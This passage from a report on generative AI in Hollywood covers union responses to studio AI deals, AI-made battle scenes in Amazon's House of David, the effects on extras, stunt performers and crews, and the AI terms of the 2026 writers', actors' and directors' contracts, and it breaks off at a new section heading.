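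The unions' reaction to a similar deal at a rival studio gives some idea of what they might have said. On 11 December 2025, Disney (2025) announced that it would license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for its video generator, Sora, show some of the resulting fan videos on Disney+ and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The agreement covered animated, masked and creature characters but excluded actors' likenesses. TheWrap's *Unions Raise Flag on Disney-OpenAI Deal’s Infringement Concerns* described that exclusion as a key demand of the performers' union.

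In Writers Guild of America East's *WGA on Disney-Sora Licensing Deal* (2025), the leaders of both guild branches told members that AI companies had stolen vast libraries of their work and that Disney's deal "appears to sanction" the theft. They promised to question Disney about the terms at the AI meetings their 2023 contract provided for. A year earlier, the guild had accused the studios in a letter of having "done nothing to stop this theft", as the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild demands studios stop tech companies from training AI* (2024) reported. The guild was responding to an Atlantic report about a training collection that included dialogue from more than 53,000 films, according to Señal News' *WGA calls on studios to tackle unauthorized AI use of screenplays* (2024).

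SAG-AFTRA was much calmer. In a statement printed in full in Gizmodo's *Hollywood’s Labor Unions Respond to Disney’s Dystopian New AI Deal*, the union said it would "closely monitor" the deal and acknowledged that both companies had contacted it and given assurances. It directed its anger at Google, whose safeguards against copying performers it called inadequate. Gizmodo reported that in January Astin and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland saw some potential for transparency and progress in the arrangement, although Crabtree-Ireland admitted he did not know all the details. The Animation Guild, whose members draw the kind of characters Disney was licensing, raised concerns about the effects on its members and on families, according to Vitrina's *The Animation Guild Weighs In On Disney, OpenAI Relationship*.

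The difference makes sense because the deal excluded actors' faces and voices but included Disney-owned characters that writers and animators had created. If the unions followed the same pattern with Amazon, SAG-AFTRA would mainly have asked about consent, and the WGA about training and payment. The writers' complaint is more awkward to make at Amazon, because the guild had been asking studios to sue the technology companies that took their films, and Amazon's studio and technology company have the same owner.

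SAG-AFTRA made two general statements about AI on 26 March, neither of them about Amazon. Crabtree-Ireland told a labour summit in Washington that bargaining had been "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). The union also welcomed the Trump administration's AI policy framework and said that its members' performances, voices and likenesses were "not raw material to be used without consent", as Kornick reported in *Hollywood union praises Trump's AI policy as 'protections for human creativity'* (2026).

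### Spielberg, Bateman and the audience

Steven Spielberg took a position between the unions and the studio at the South by Southwest festival in Austin in March. No Film School's *Steven Spielberg Gave a Filmmaking Masterclass at SXSW* quotes him as saying "I am for AI in many different disciplines" but opposing AI "that replaces a creative individual". He had not used AI on a film "yet", according to RTÉ's *Steven Spielberg says AI cannot replace creativity*, and he said that in his writers' room "all the seats are occupied".

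Axios placed these remarks just before its interview with Cheng, as a sign that prominent directors were softening, and concluded that "universal fear is now curiosity". The article quoted Spielberg, two Amazon executives and no union, which is too little evidence for so broad a claim. Spielberg was not discussing Amazon, and his standard was different from Cheng's. He wanted people to keep their seats in the room, which would protect jobs, while under Cheng's model one writer working alone could still be the creator in the loop. Spielberg did leave open who counts as a creative individual, so it is unclear whether drawing storyboards is one of the "many different disciplines" where he would accept AI.

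The filmmaker and actor Justine Bateman did criticise Amazon, though over a different use of AI. Fans had objected when Prime Video used AI to produce English voice tracks for Japanese anime, and TIME's *Justine Bateman* (2026) set out her view that technology companies' reliance on AI damages the quality of creative work. The dubbing did not involve AI Studio's production tools, but it is a fair test of the claim that AI is "an enhancement not a replacement", because voice actors normally record English dubs. Amazon could reasonably answer that without AI, perhaps nobody would have paid for an English version of some of those series, which is Erwin's argument on a smaller scale.

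A Substack commentary, marsmag's *Amazon's Next Big Bet*, also discussed the company and looked at people missing from Amazon's list. It predicted that convincing generated crowds could "crater the already low-paid entry path" for actors who start in background work. Because these actors have no creative control, they are easy to overlook in a promise about it. They take the work for the day's pay and the chance to meet someone who might offer them a bigger part.

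Bateman, who runs a festival for films made without AI, expected audiences to seek out human storytelling eventually. SAG-AFTRA had similarly said of Norwood that viewers were not interested in computer-generated work cut off from human experience. If they are right, studios will have to keep hiring people whatever their contracts allow. But Cheng had said in Miami that the aim was "really about not wanting the audience to know there is a difference".

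## The battle scenes of House of David, and the fears of stunt performers and crews

*House of David*, which Amazon offered in February as an example of finished AI work, tells the story of the biblical shepherd who kills Goliath and becomes king. Amazon MGM Studios makes the series with Wonder Project, Jon Erwin's faith-based production company. The first season drew 44 million viewers, and the second opened on 5 October 2025 on Wonder Project's subscription channel within Prime Video. Erwin's team experimented with AI products from Runway, Luma, Google and Adobe. Because these products came from other companies, the series is better evidence of how using AI affects a production than of how good Amazon's own tools are.

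### How the team built its battles

Erwin's production designer, who was already getting impressive results with AI, introduced him to it. In an interview with Runway, which the company published to promote its video generator, Erwin said he first used the tools to show people roughly what he wanted a scene to look like. Some of the images were so good that the team raised their resolution and put them in the show.

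The first season's main test of AI was a sequence in episode six about Goliath's origins. The team filmed actors in front of green screens and used AI to make the dark sky, the mountains and the winged angels, according to the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*. Erwin said this took a couple of weeks instead of four or five months. The hard part was getting the shots to match, a problem Amazon later set out to solve with its own tools.

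For the second season's battles, the team started by filming a real actor with a real camera. In a Wired interview reported in TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2*, Erwin compared the filmed performance to the hand inside a puppet, and the digital world around the actor to the puppet. The team made that world with three kinds of tool. An image generator produces a still picture, such as a valley full of soldiers, and a video generator sets it in motion. An "up-res" tool then adds enough detail for the picture to be used alongside ordinary footage. Vu Technologies (2025), which supplied equipment for the season, named Runway's Gen-3 Alpha as the model that turned images into video.

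For other scenes, the production used two large LED walls, which displayed a landscape behind the actors during filming. Artists generated some of the scenery from photographs taken for season one, and could change it during the shoot. The walls let actors see the setting of the scene, which a green screen doesn't.

Published counts of the AI shots differ. Counts for the first season range from about 70 to 73, and Allard School of Law's *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life* gave a total of 850 effects shots, so about one in twelve used AI. For the second season, Chattaway quoted Erwin's figure of more than 350, the Miami Herald gave 400, and the podcast Denoised's *Adobe Acquires Invoke.ai + Launches Custom Model Service* gave 253. Even the lowest of these is more than three times the first season's count.

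Jeff Thomas, a generative AI filmmaker who directed two episodes of season two, said each episode cost less than $5 million. Studios had assumed the show would need $12 million to $15 million an episode. Erwin declined to disclose the budgets, so nobody outside the production can check the saving or work out how much of it came from AI. Some may have come from ordinary savings, such as casting a newcomer as David. Erwin also has a business interest in the method, because in April 2026 he launched Innovative Dream, an Amazon-backed company that will rent virtual production facilities to other studios.

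### Who did the work, and under which contracts

The production shot the first season on location in Greece and moved part of the second to an LED wall in Los Angeles. Jon Gunn, who runs the series with Erwin, said in TV Insider's *‘House of David’* that he and his colleagues had "fought really hard" to build sets in difficult places, and that he thought the show was the largest ever to film in Greece. He said about 700 people worked on it, while Erwin's figure for season one was 600. If both numbers are right, the team used several times as much AI without employing fewer people, which supports Erwin's case. But both are rough, and neither man said how many days the work lasted.

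Neither Amazon nor Wonder Project appears to have said which union agreements covered the shoot. This matters most for the extras, because SAG-AFTRA's rules on hiring background actors apply only in certain American production areas. The men filmed in armour in Greece were probably not covered, while extras filmed in front of the wall in Los Angeles would be more likely to be. Erwin, like Cheng, argues that AI can bring work back to California. If he is right, more of the work would come under union contracts, but a production that generates its crowds will not need many extras there either.

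### Scenes that nobody would have paid for

Erwin pointed out that the Bible puts 100,000 men on each side of the battle, and that nobody had ever shown it at that size "because we've never had the resources". He is right that most of his digital soldiers did not replace anyone, since no studio would have hired 200,000 extras. Videomaker's *Background actors worry studios will replace them with body scans* describes an older method, "crowd tiling", in which an editor copies and pastes a small group of extras to fill a large space. The number of jobs lost is the number of extras the production would have hired without the digital soldiers, perhaps a few hundred for a big battle, minus the number it did hire.

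His argument is strongest for the first season. When he pitched the series, he was an outsider with an expensive idea, and executives told him to think of a smaller one. By the second season, Amazon had a hit. Without AI, it might have paid for more extras and conventional effects, or settled for smaller battles, but it would hardly have abandoned the show. So some of the AI in season two probably replaced work that Amazon would otherwise have paid for.

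The prequel, *The Old Stories: Moses*, used AI much more extensively. Erwin thought of it over Christmas 2025, and Amazon approved it in January after seeing a four-minute trailer made entirely with AI. He then shot all three episodes in one week, with a crew of 100, on a soundstage in Culver City. Ben Kingsley, who played Moses, had only a short gap between other jobs. The team generated the water for the parting of the Red Sea in under an hour, trying 18 versions. The palace columns were cardboard boxes, which AI covered with carvings. The set had room for only 20 extras, so the team added hundreds more with AI.

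Asked about the extras this displaced, Erwin said the right comparison was with no show at all, because "Moses" would "have never been made otherwise". That is plausible, given Kingsley's schedule. But a hundred people for a week is a small fraction of the work that 700 people did in Greece. Erwin told the Miami Herald that his "line in the sand" was replacing an actor, and he kept AI away from Kingsley's performance, though he used it to make Kingsley look younger. He evidently doesn't count the people in the crowd as actors in that sense, but their union does.

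Justine Bateman told Wired that AI would make sense if Hollywood were short of writers, actors or location managers, but said, "We have more workers than we have jobs." In her view, AI served only a chief executive's wish for wider profit margins.

### Stunt performers and the scanner

Battle scenes employ stunt performers as well as extras, and a stunt coordinator plans the falls and hires the people who do them. In 2023 Arab News' *Rise of the machines* quoted Freddy Bouciegues, the stunt coordinator on *Free Guy* and *Terminator: Dark Fate*, as saying, "It's really a scary time right now." He said the technology was improving exponentially. The article warned that cheaper software could make car chases and shootouts with few people or none, and that studios were requiring stunt and background performers to have their bodies scanned, often without telling them how or when the images would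 be used.

Alexandria Rubalcaba's experience shows how little an extra might know. According to Michigan Public's *Movie extras worry they'll be replaced by AI* (2023), she had worked for four weeks on the Disney+ series *WandaVision* when the production scanned her and other background actors in a trailer fitted with a rig of cameras to make digital replicas. Rubalcaba said she was told to hold her hands out, turn this way and that, and look scared. With enough pictures from different angles, a computer can build a figure that animators can pose and move. Michael Fink, a visual-effects specialist quoted by Capital & Main that year, called the role of extras "exceptionally vulnerable".

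The 2023 American contract dealt with part of this by requiring notice, consent and a description of the use. British performers were still fighting for stronger terms two years later. In December 2025, Equity, the British actors' union, asked 7,732 actors, stunt performers and dancers whether they would refuse digital scans to win better protection against AI. Tabahriti reported for Reuters that 75 per cent voted, or about 5,800 people, and that 99.6 per cent of them said yes.

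The ballot was only indicative, so it did not allow members to lawfully begin refusing scans, but Equity warned that it could hold a formal one. According to the trade publication IBC, this was the first time the union had balloted its whole film and television section. The vote was not about Amazon, and the result doesn't separate stunt performers' opinions from actors', but it was so lopsided that the two groups' opinions can't have differed much. Performers who refuse to be scanned can disrupt a production without going on strike, since a film that plans to use digital replicas for crowds or falls needs performers to scan.

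A performer's refusal to be copied has no effect on generated figures that copy nobody. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, an account of the union's 2026 contract, producers justify these synthetic performers as a way to do something "impossible to do with a human performer, even a stunt performer", in some cases because it is too dangerous. A generated fall can't injure anyone, but stunt performers have a trade because the work is dangerous, and coordinators are skilled at making it survivable. If producers may call any hard fall too dangerous, they could use the safety argument to replace trained people who were willing and able to do the work.

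Scanning can also take work from people who are not scanned. David Fincher used AI throughout *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, a Netflix film starring Brad Pitt, according to Strange (2026), in *Did David Fincher’s AI Brad Pitt Just Hand Hollywood the Blueprint*. The lead actors were unavailable for one beach scene, so Fincher filmed the beach without them, scanned their bodies, recorded how they walked and added them later. He said that he could not alter their performances, and that "the behavior is sacred". He also argued that anyone who hates AI should have objected to the more laborious techniques he used on *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* in 2008.

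Fincher has a point about the older techniques, which nobody treated as a scandal. But *Benjamin Button* needed a computer to make Pitt age backwards, whereas the beach scene could have been shot with two men walking. Strange would have preferred a body double, filmed from behind. American union rules protect a star whose scan a studio uses, but they give nothing to the double who would have done the walking.

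### One battle, made three ways

Suppose a series spends three days filming a battle in Los Angeles under SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract, with 20 stunt performers and 180 background actors playing the soldiers. Each background actor earns $187 a day, the union rate when the 2023 strike began, and each stunt performer earns $1,100 a day, close to the minimum at that time. These figures are illustrative. Rates have since risen, and the figures exclude overtime, benefits and extra pay for dangerous stunts.

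If the producer hires everyone, the background actors cost 180 × $187 × 3, or $100,980, and the stunt performers cost 20 × $1,100 × 3, or $66,000.

In the second version, the producer hires 50 background actors for all three days, scans them and fills the other 130 places with their replicas. The background bill falls to $28,050, because the contract requires no extra pay for these actors when their replicas appear in the same production. The producer also scans the 20 stunt performers, films them on the first day and uses their replicas for the fighting on the other two. The stunt bill stays at $66,000, because stunt performers count as principal performers and the producer must pay them for the days their replicas are used.

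In the third version, software generates 194 of the soldiers, and the producer hires six stunt performers for the fights close to the camera, at a cost of $19,800.

| | Performers' pay | Who must consent to the digital figures | Who loses work without a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired performers only | $166,980 | Nobody, as there are none | Nobody |
| Scanned performers | $94,050 | All 50 background actors and 20 stunt performers | 130 background actors |
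| Generated figures | $19,800 | Nobody, if the figures resemble no real performer | 180 background actors and 14 stunt performers |

The scanned version assumes that 50 background actors are enough to meet the contract's daily minimum. If the producer sent those 50 home after the first day and kept using their replicas in the battle, SAG-AFTRA could argue that the producer was using the replicas to avoid hiring them. The 130 who were never hired would find it much harder to complain, because they were never scanned.

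A producer that uses generated soldiers may owe the union notice and a negotiation over pay. *House of David* is closest to this case, with real people near the camera and generated soldiers behind them. The producer could reply that a figure a few pixels high on a distant hill isn't a performer, or that filling a hillside with soldiers is ordinary visual-effects work, which the contract exempts. Those arguments would be harder to make about a soldier whose face fills the screen.

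Even the most expensive version costs only about 3 per cent of a $5 million episode. Studios priced the series at $12 million an episode and it came in at less than half that, a gap that leaving out extras' wages can't explain. Most of the saving has to come from everything else a big battle needs. Two hundred soldiers require armour, make-up, meals, transport and a crew to film them, and a conventional production would then spend months on effects. People who work off screen may therefore lose more paid work than the extras.

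### Crews and effects artists

Crews have weaker protection than performers. Their union, IATSE, published its Core Principles for Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology in 2023. According to Duke University's summary, the union welcomes AI as a tool for its members as long as they do not lose jobs to it. These principles are union policy, so a studio can ignore them without breaking an agreement.

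IATSE's 2024 contract with the studios turned a small part of the policy into a rule. When the union announced the deal, it said that no employer could require a worker to write AI prompts in a way that displaced anyone the agreement covered. But the rule is about what an employer may demand of someone it has hired. It would be hard to apply to a battle that a producer planned from the start with six soldiers and a video generator, because the costumers who would have fitted the other 194 suits of armour would never be hired.

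Visual-effects artists are even more exposed, because many have no union contract. Conventional computer graphics could take hundreds of artists several months. Studios had already outsourced much of the most laborious work, cutting actors out of their backgrounds frame by frame, to companies in India and other places with lower wages. If AI takes over that task, many of the people who lose work will be overseas and not represented by an American union.

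In the first season of *House of David*, 777 of the 850 effects shots used no generative AI, so the show is not evidence that the trade is disappearing. *Moses* had AI artists working beside the editors on the studio floor. *The Limits of Disruption*, an academic paper on effects work, notes that researchers have worried particularly about displacement and deskilling. Deskilling can affect even artists who keep their jobs. An artist who used to build a wave and now picks the best of 18 generated ones may have less use for the skill that once made her hard to replace.

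The same paper notes that some practitioners and producers try to calm fears of AI by pointing to safeguards for image rights and likeness. These safeguards help performers whose faces are in a shot, but not the artists who made the storm behind them. Duke University suggests that intellectual property rights may keep some production workers' creations out of AI training, though a studio normally owns what its employees make. It adds that these rights do not protect anyone from being replaced.

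## The 2026 union contracts, bargained while Amazon built its tools

Hollywood's crews could not renegotiate their AI rules until 2027, but the writers', actors' and directors' contracts all ended in May or June 2026. All three unions reached new four-year agreements with the studios without striking. SAG-AFTRA bargained first, partly to have more time to negotiate over AI, according to TheWrap's *Directors Guild Begins Final Stage of 2026 Hollywood Labor Contract Cycle*. SAG-AFTRA's talks paused in mid-March so the studios could negotiate with the writers, whose agreement is dated 4 April. The actors' talks resumed on 27 April and ended in a deal on 2 May, the AMPTP announced. The directors began talks on 11 May, and the DGA (2026) announced their deal on 9 June.

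Amazon was building its tools during the same months and did not present Project Nara until May, after the writers and actors had settled. The unions were therefore writing rules for software that few of their members had used.

| | Writers (WGA) | Performers (SAG-AFTRA) | Directors (DGA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative agreement | 4 April | 2 May | 9 June |
| Ratification | 24 April | 4 June | Announced 26 June |
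| Votes in favour | 90.38% | 91.42% | No figures given |
| Contract ends | 1 May 2030 | 30 June 2030 | 30 June 2030 |

Writers Guild members voted 4,282 to 456 for their contract (WGA, 2026). In *DGA Membership Ratifies New Contract by Overwhelming Margin* (2026), the Directors Guild's president, the film-maker Christopher Nolan, and its chief executive, Russell Hollander, announced that members had voted "overwhelmingly" in favour of theirs, but gave no count.

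Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reported for the Associated Press that everyone had expected the actors to approve their contract, and only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted. Fewer than 18 per cent of all members voted for the deal, down from about 30 per cent in 2023, and fewer than 2 per cent voted against it, down from about 8 per cent. Low turnout could mean that members were content, tired or sure of the result, but the vote does suggest that the AI terms provoked much less organised opposition than the previous ones had.

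### What the writers got

The writers' union went into the talks with its health fund in trouble. According to the WGA's summary of the contract, the plan's in-network costs had risen 13 per cent a year since 2019, while a shrinking industry left fewer writers in work. A writer could qualify for coverage by earning about $47,000 a year, but had to earn nearly $190,000 for the studios' contributions to cover the average cost of care. The guild expects the new contract to bring the fund at least $321 million more over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. From 2027, the most a member can owe in a year for in-network care will also rise, from $1,000 to $2,500.

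The AI gains were small by comparison. The guild kept its 2023 protections and won a requirement that studios give notice when they license writers' work for AI training. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* concluded that the writers had apparently traded AI enforcement for the health money. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) differs slightly, describing the usual three-year term as the guild's main concession. The two sides settled everything as one package, so outsiders can't tell which concession was traded for which gain. But a union that urgently needs money for its members' medical bills is not in a good position to hold out for a new AI clause.

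The health fund's income also depends on how many writers have work, because studios contribute a percentage of writers' earnings. The rate rises from 13 per cent to 16.75 per cent by the second year. If total earnings fell by more than about 22 per cent, the fund would take in less than it did at the old rate, leaving aside changes to the caps. A studio that used AI to hire fewer writers would therefore weaken the fund without breaking the contribution rules.

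One of the less publicised terms does protect jobs. Starting with writers' rooms that open in January 2027, more big-budget streaming series will have to employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner (the writer in charge), and cannot use software to fill either of those two positions.

### Notice of training licences, and why Amazon may never have to give it

The training clause is narrower than the guild's summary makes it sound. Under the memorandum of agreement that the WGA (2026) published, a studio must notify the guild only if it licenses scripts to a "non-affiliated third party", for payment, to train a "public-facing commercially available" system that creates new outputs. The guild can then require the studio to meet confidentially to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the studio does not have to pay writers.

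The actors got almost the same clause for recorded performances, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), an abridged version of the union's own summary. The directors also won notice of training licences, according to the Miami Herald's *DGA's board backs tentative contract with major studios*.

These clauses suit a studio that sells an outside AI company access to its library. Amazon trains its models in-house, so it has no outside customer and receives no licence fee, and so far it has reserved the models for production partners. Even if Amazon Web Services sold such a model to the public, the writers' clause would probably still not apply, because AWS and the studio belong to the same company. Amazon is also unlikely to sell a competitor access to its library, since Albert Cheng has insisted that its material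 not end up in other companies' models.

The writers can still question Amazon at their twice-yearly AI meetings, and its studio companies are again listed as employers bound by the contract. The new wording also preserves the guild's right under federal labour law to request information it needs to enforce the AI article. Both are useful for finding out what Amazon is training, but the guild has no new right to payment for that training.

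All three unions had reason to want a share of any money studios earned from AI companies. TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* reported that the studios would not agree to this. They argued that nobody had yet turned licensing to AI companies into a real source of revenue, and they did not want to bargain over hypothetical deals. The best-known deal, Disney's partnership with OpenAI, had just collapsed because OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora. The studios' argument was fair for licence income, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out in-house training, which Amazon was already doing. In-house training pays off through lower production costs instead of fees that the unions could claim a share of.

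### The fee for synthetic performers

SAG-AFTRA's main demand was that an AI performance should cost a studio as much as a human one, according to The Week's *Actors union and studios seal deal amid growing AI concerns*. The union was expected to propose a payment for the use of synthetic performers, which people in the industry called the "Tilly tax", after Tilly Norwood. A producer who used a synthetic performer would pay into a compensation fund whatever a union member would have earned for the part.

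Two studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not consider it because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for its members. That reason is easier to defend for leading roles than for crowds, since Amazon had already released a series with AI-generated soldiers.

The union instead won a test for using these characters, which the contract now calls "Synthetics". The studios accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and state that they do not intend to use a Synthetic in a human role that a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The contract also keeps the 2023 duty to notify the union and bargain, and sets a strict schedule for the bargaining. If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and ask for more than the wage an actor would have received.

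The most useful part of the test is that a Synthetic has to offer significantly more than a digital replica of a real performer could, as well as more than the performer in person. Suppose a producer wants a Synthetic to play a harbour pilot because the script has her swept off a burning deck, which no actor could safely do. The union can reply that the producer should hire an actor and use a digital replica of her for the fall, with her consent and for pay. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who led the union's negotiations, told TheWrap that the two technologies can do almost the same things, so he thinks the rule leaves few good reasons to use a Synthetic. His argument also limits how far producers can use safety as an excuse, which had worried stunt performers.

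The two sides did not define "significant additional value", which is a weakness. Critics inside the union think the phrase is too vague and expect studios to test it, RedShark News reported. Crabtree-Ireland sees some advantage in the vagueness. A studio cannot know how an arbitrator will read the phrase, he said, and "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent". He expects the whole process to take about a month, which a producer would have to allow for when booking stages and actors.

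Suppose the pilot's role would pay an actor $20,000. Under the Tilly tax, a producer who uses a synthetic pilot instead owes $20,000 every time. Under the contract, a producer who does so without the union's agreement pays damages only after losing an arbitration. If the producer sees a one-in-four chance of losing, the damages would have to reach $80,000 for the expected cost to match the tax. In general, they would have to equal the wage divided by the chance of losing. The contract lets an arbitrator award more than the wage but sets no figure, so studios will have to guess the amount until somebody brings a case.

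On the other hand, a tax would have let any studio replace an actor by paying, which Amazon could easily have afforded. The new rule at least gives the union grounds to argue that a person should play the part. The studios also agree that human performers "will continue to perform services" under the contract, which brings a version of Cheng's March promise, that Amazon would always use human actors, closer to an enforceable duty.

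The test works less well for crowds. It covers a role that "would otherwise be performed by a human", and a producer could argue, as Jon Erwin has, that nobody would have hired people to play most of a generated army. The union would have a stronger case that humans would otherwise have played the first few hundred soldiers.

### Copies of real actors

SAG-AFTRA made more definite progress on digital replicas. In 2023, most people thought of a replica as something made by scanning an actor. A production can now build one from the footage it shot for the film. Under the new contract, these "no scan" replicas carry the same protections as the others.

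The union also narrowed one of the phrases that members had criticized in 2023. Studios can alter a performance without new consent if it stays substantially as "scripted". Critics had worried that a producer might rewrite the script later and claim the change was scripted. The word now refers only to a script that the actor received by the last day she performed the scene.

Pay improved most for replicas that the producer did not make while employing the actor. Studios previously needed the actor's consent but could negotiate any fee. They now owe at least the union's day rate, plus residuals wherever a live performance would have earned them. For these replicas, the union came much closer to the equal pay it had wanted for synthetic performers. The summary lists no new pay for background actors whose replicas are used to enlarge a crowd in the same film, so scanning 50 extras and multiplying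 them still saves a producer as much money as before.

Studios will also need an actor's consent to dub her into another language with a copy of her voice, for films and programmes that begin shooting from July 2027. The old contract let them do this without asking. The change will matter to Amazon because it sells series around the world, though it could still hire a voice actor to dub a series without that consent. The rule probably would not have covered the AI dubs of Japanese anime that Justine Bateman criticised, because the studios that made those shows did not hire their casts under this contract.

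Producers must also limit access to a replica and make reasonable efforts to protect it from theft, which fills a gap the union admitted in 2023. If they sell a replica, they remain responsible for how the buyer treats it, unless the buyer accepts the contract's rules in writing and the union approves the buyer's finances. Producers need an "articulable business reason" to request a scan, but they do not have to volunteer it. An actor who wants to know the reason has to ask, and she may be reluctant to do so because she wants to seem easy to work with.

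The strike rule may prove the most important of these. Previously, a studio could keep using an actor's replica during a strike if the actor had consented beforehand. The new contract forbids this when the use requires consent and the actor could lawfully refuse to work. Without the change, studios could have entered the next strike with a stock of approved replicas, and each year of scanning would have made a strike less effective.

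### Directors and generated footage

The directors' talks drew less attention but produced the clearest AI rule of the three. The DGA (2026) renewed its 2023 safeguards, which require that a person do its members' work, and added that the director controls any footage AI generates for a project. *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), the DGA's guide for television directors, states the rule as "footage is footage", whether it comes from a camera or a computer. Studios must also tell directors during hiring negotiations whether and how a project will use AI, and employers will pay for a programme to teach members new skills.

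In practice, a studio cannot have one director film a battle and leave the generated half to a technical team that answers to someone else. This gives directors more authority than the 2023 contract, which required only consultation. But according to the guide, the studio still only has to consult the director before using generative AI on creative elements. A director can reject a generated storm and have it redone, but the contract does not entitle her to film it with a wave tank and extras instead.

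It was also a fairly easy concession for Amazon, which had been promising since March to keep the creator in the loop. The skills programme may even help the company, because it will train directors to use tools like Nara.

The studios' top executives also promised to lobby for a federal tax incentive to keep film production in the United States. Cheng had been asking for tax incentives for "AI assisted" production. The directors want an incentive because their members need jobs, so they and Amazon could lobby together for the money but disagree about how many people a production must employ to qualify.

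### Four years without a strike

Hollywood contracts normally last three years. The AMPTP first asked for five, according to Italy Meets Hollywood, and settled for four with each union. TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* called the longer term "rare but not unheard-of". In its members' magazine, SAG-AFTRA said it had agreed only after the employers made the extra year worthwhile. By the end of October, SAG-AFTRA members had also approved four-year contracts for television animation, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026).

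Critics object that the unions have given up their strongest weapon, the strike, for longer than anyone can predict the technology. SAG-AFTRA cannot strike over AI until 2030. Its previous contract lasted less than three years, and in that time Amazon set up AI Studio, released two seasons of *House of David* and announced Project Nara. If the tools keep changing that quickly, the May 2026 terms will cover several generations of software that the negotiators had not seen.

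Arbitration is only a partial substitute. An arbitrator can decide whether a producer broke the "significant additional value" rule, but cannot add a training fee or a minimum crowd size because circumstances have changed. The writers' memorandum refers to a committee that can amend the agreement during its term, but the guild would have to persuade the studios there without the threat of a walkout.

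Supporters of the deals point to what the unions got in return for the extra year. Besides the health money, the actors got a merger of the two pension plans that had divided their earnings since the Screen Actors Guild and AFTRA joined in 2012. According to the Association of Talent Agents, nearly a thousand members a year had failed to qualify for either pension although they had earned enough in total. The studios also let choreographers into the actors' contract for the first time. The raises in basic pay look less generous. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* compared the new raises of 3 per cent a year with the 7, 4 and 3.5 per cent that followed the 2023 strike.

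They also remember what that strike cost. The Week put the industry's 2023 losses at billions of dollars, and production had not recovered by 2026. Writers would have had the most to lose from another long stoppage, because their health fund is financed by a percentage of their pay, and they earn very little while on strike. Nolan told the directors that, given the gains, a four-year contract was "both appropriate and necessary" for stability while the industry was contracting. The AMPTP congratulated the directors and also claimed the deal would make the whole business more stable.

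The four-year contracts bar strikes until 2030, a year longer than a normal three-year contract would have. The studios had wanted five years. The extra year is only part of the critics' objection, which applies to any long contract that fixes AI rules without a way to reopen them. A clause letting the unions renegotiate only the AI terms after a year or two would have addressed that objection better than a three-year contract, but the WGA's summary lists no such clause.

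The four-year term also had a tactical purpose. Lefèvre wrote in *Nolan's DGA closes Hollywood's labor cycle* that Nolan resisted a five-year term and took four so that the directors' contract would end at about the same time as the writers' and actors'. The three contracts expire within two months of each other in 2030. In 2023 the directors settled while the writers were on strike. If all three unions held out together, the studios would have far more trouble continuing production, particularly now that they cannot use actors' replicas to get through a strike.

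How much leverage the unions have by then will depend on how much work still needs their members. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer who chairs the entertainment practice at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that bargaining over real projects in the meantime would help establish firmer rules in the next contract. Jackson Lewis, a law firm that advises employers, similarly tells them in *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* to consider how their AI decisions will affect future bargaining. Over four years, notices and arbitrations might give the unions detailed evidence for tougher terms, or accepted exceptions might become the normal way to make television.

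The crews and animators will bargain long before that, in 2027, when they will have seen several more years of the technology than they had in 2024.

### Kathleen Kennedy's group and its framework

Some of Hollywood's most powerful people had been discussing AI privately, outside the contract talks. Kathleen Kennedy, who produced *E.T.* and *Jurassic Park* and ran Lucasfilm until January 2026, organised the meetings together with Susan Ruskin, the dean of the American Film Institute (AFI). Rushfield (2026), who had attended under a promise of secrecy, revealed them in August in *First Look*, in the trade newsletter The Ankler.

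The group first met in November 2023, just after the strikes, at the Los Angeles studio of Refik Anadol, an artist who works with AI. Jessica Sittig, a technologist who had worked at Google and Apple, had introduced Kennedy to people in Silicon Valley. She described the two sides as "neighboring tribes" that shared a future but knew little about each other. The group later moved to the AFI's campus. Mira Lane, a Google vice-president who took part, considered the campus neutral ground because the heads of the big studios and all the guilds are on the AFI's board. Each meeting included demonstrations of AI work that artists had guided themselves.

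By August 2026 the small group had grown into an event with 120 participants, which produced the group's first public document, *Human Generative Workflows*. The document calls for Hollywood to stop treating all AI as one thing. People use "AI" to mean both a familiar editing tool and a machine-made performance that replaces an actor, so they end up arguing about different things. The framework separates such uses and calls one of them a "human generative workflow", in which people use generative AI but keep detailed creative control over what it makes.

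This distinction is sensible, and Hollywood could use clearer terms. The framework would also require more than Cheng's "creator in the loop" if "granular" control means shaping the details instead of approving a finished clip. It's harder to say how to classify the team on *The Old Stories: Moses*, which generated 18 versions of the Red Sea and chose one. Neither the framework nor Cheng's promise sets a minimum number of people.

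It is not publicly known whether Amazon took part. Rushfield could not reveal the full list of participants, who included studio executives, Oscar-winning film-makers and well-known actors. The technology executive introduced by name, Lane, works for Google. Nobody has announced that Amazon endorses the document.

The framework has no legal force. Magpie, a website that summarised it, called it a discussion paper and a starting point. A union can take a studio to arbitration over the actors' rule on Synthetics or the directors' control of footage, but not for ignoring the framework. Amazon could also start calling Nara a human generative workflow without changing how many people it hires. The framework's influence will depend on whether prominent film-makers refuse to work in any other way, and whether the unions use its definitions in their next contracts.

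## Three AI-animated series and the revolt of animators

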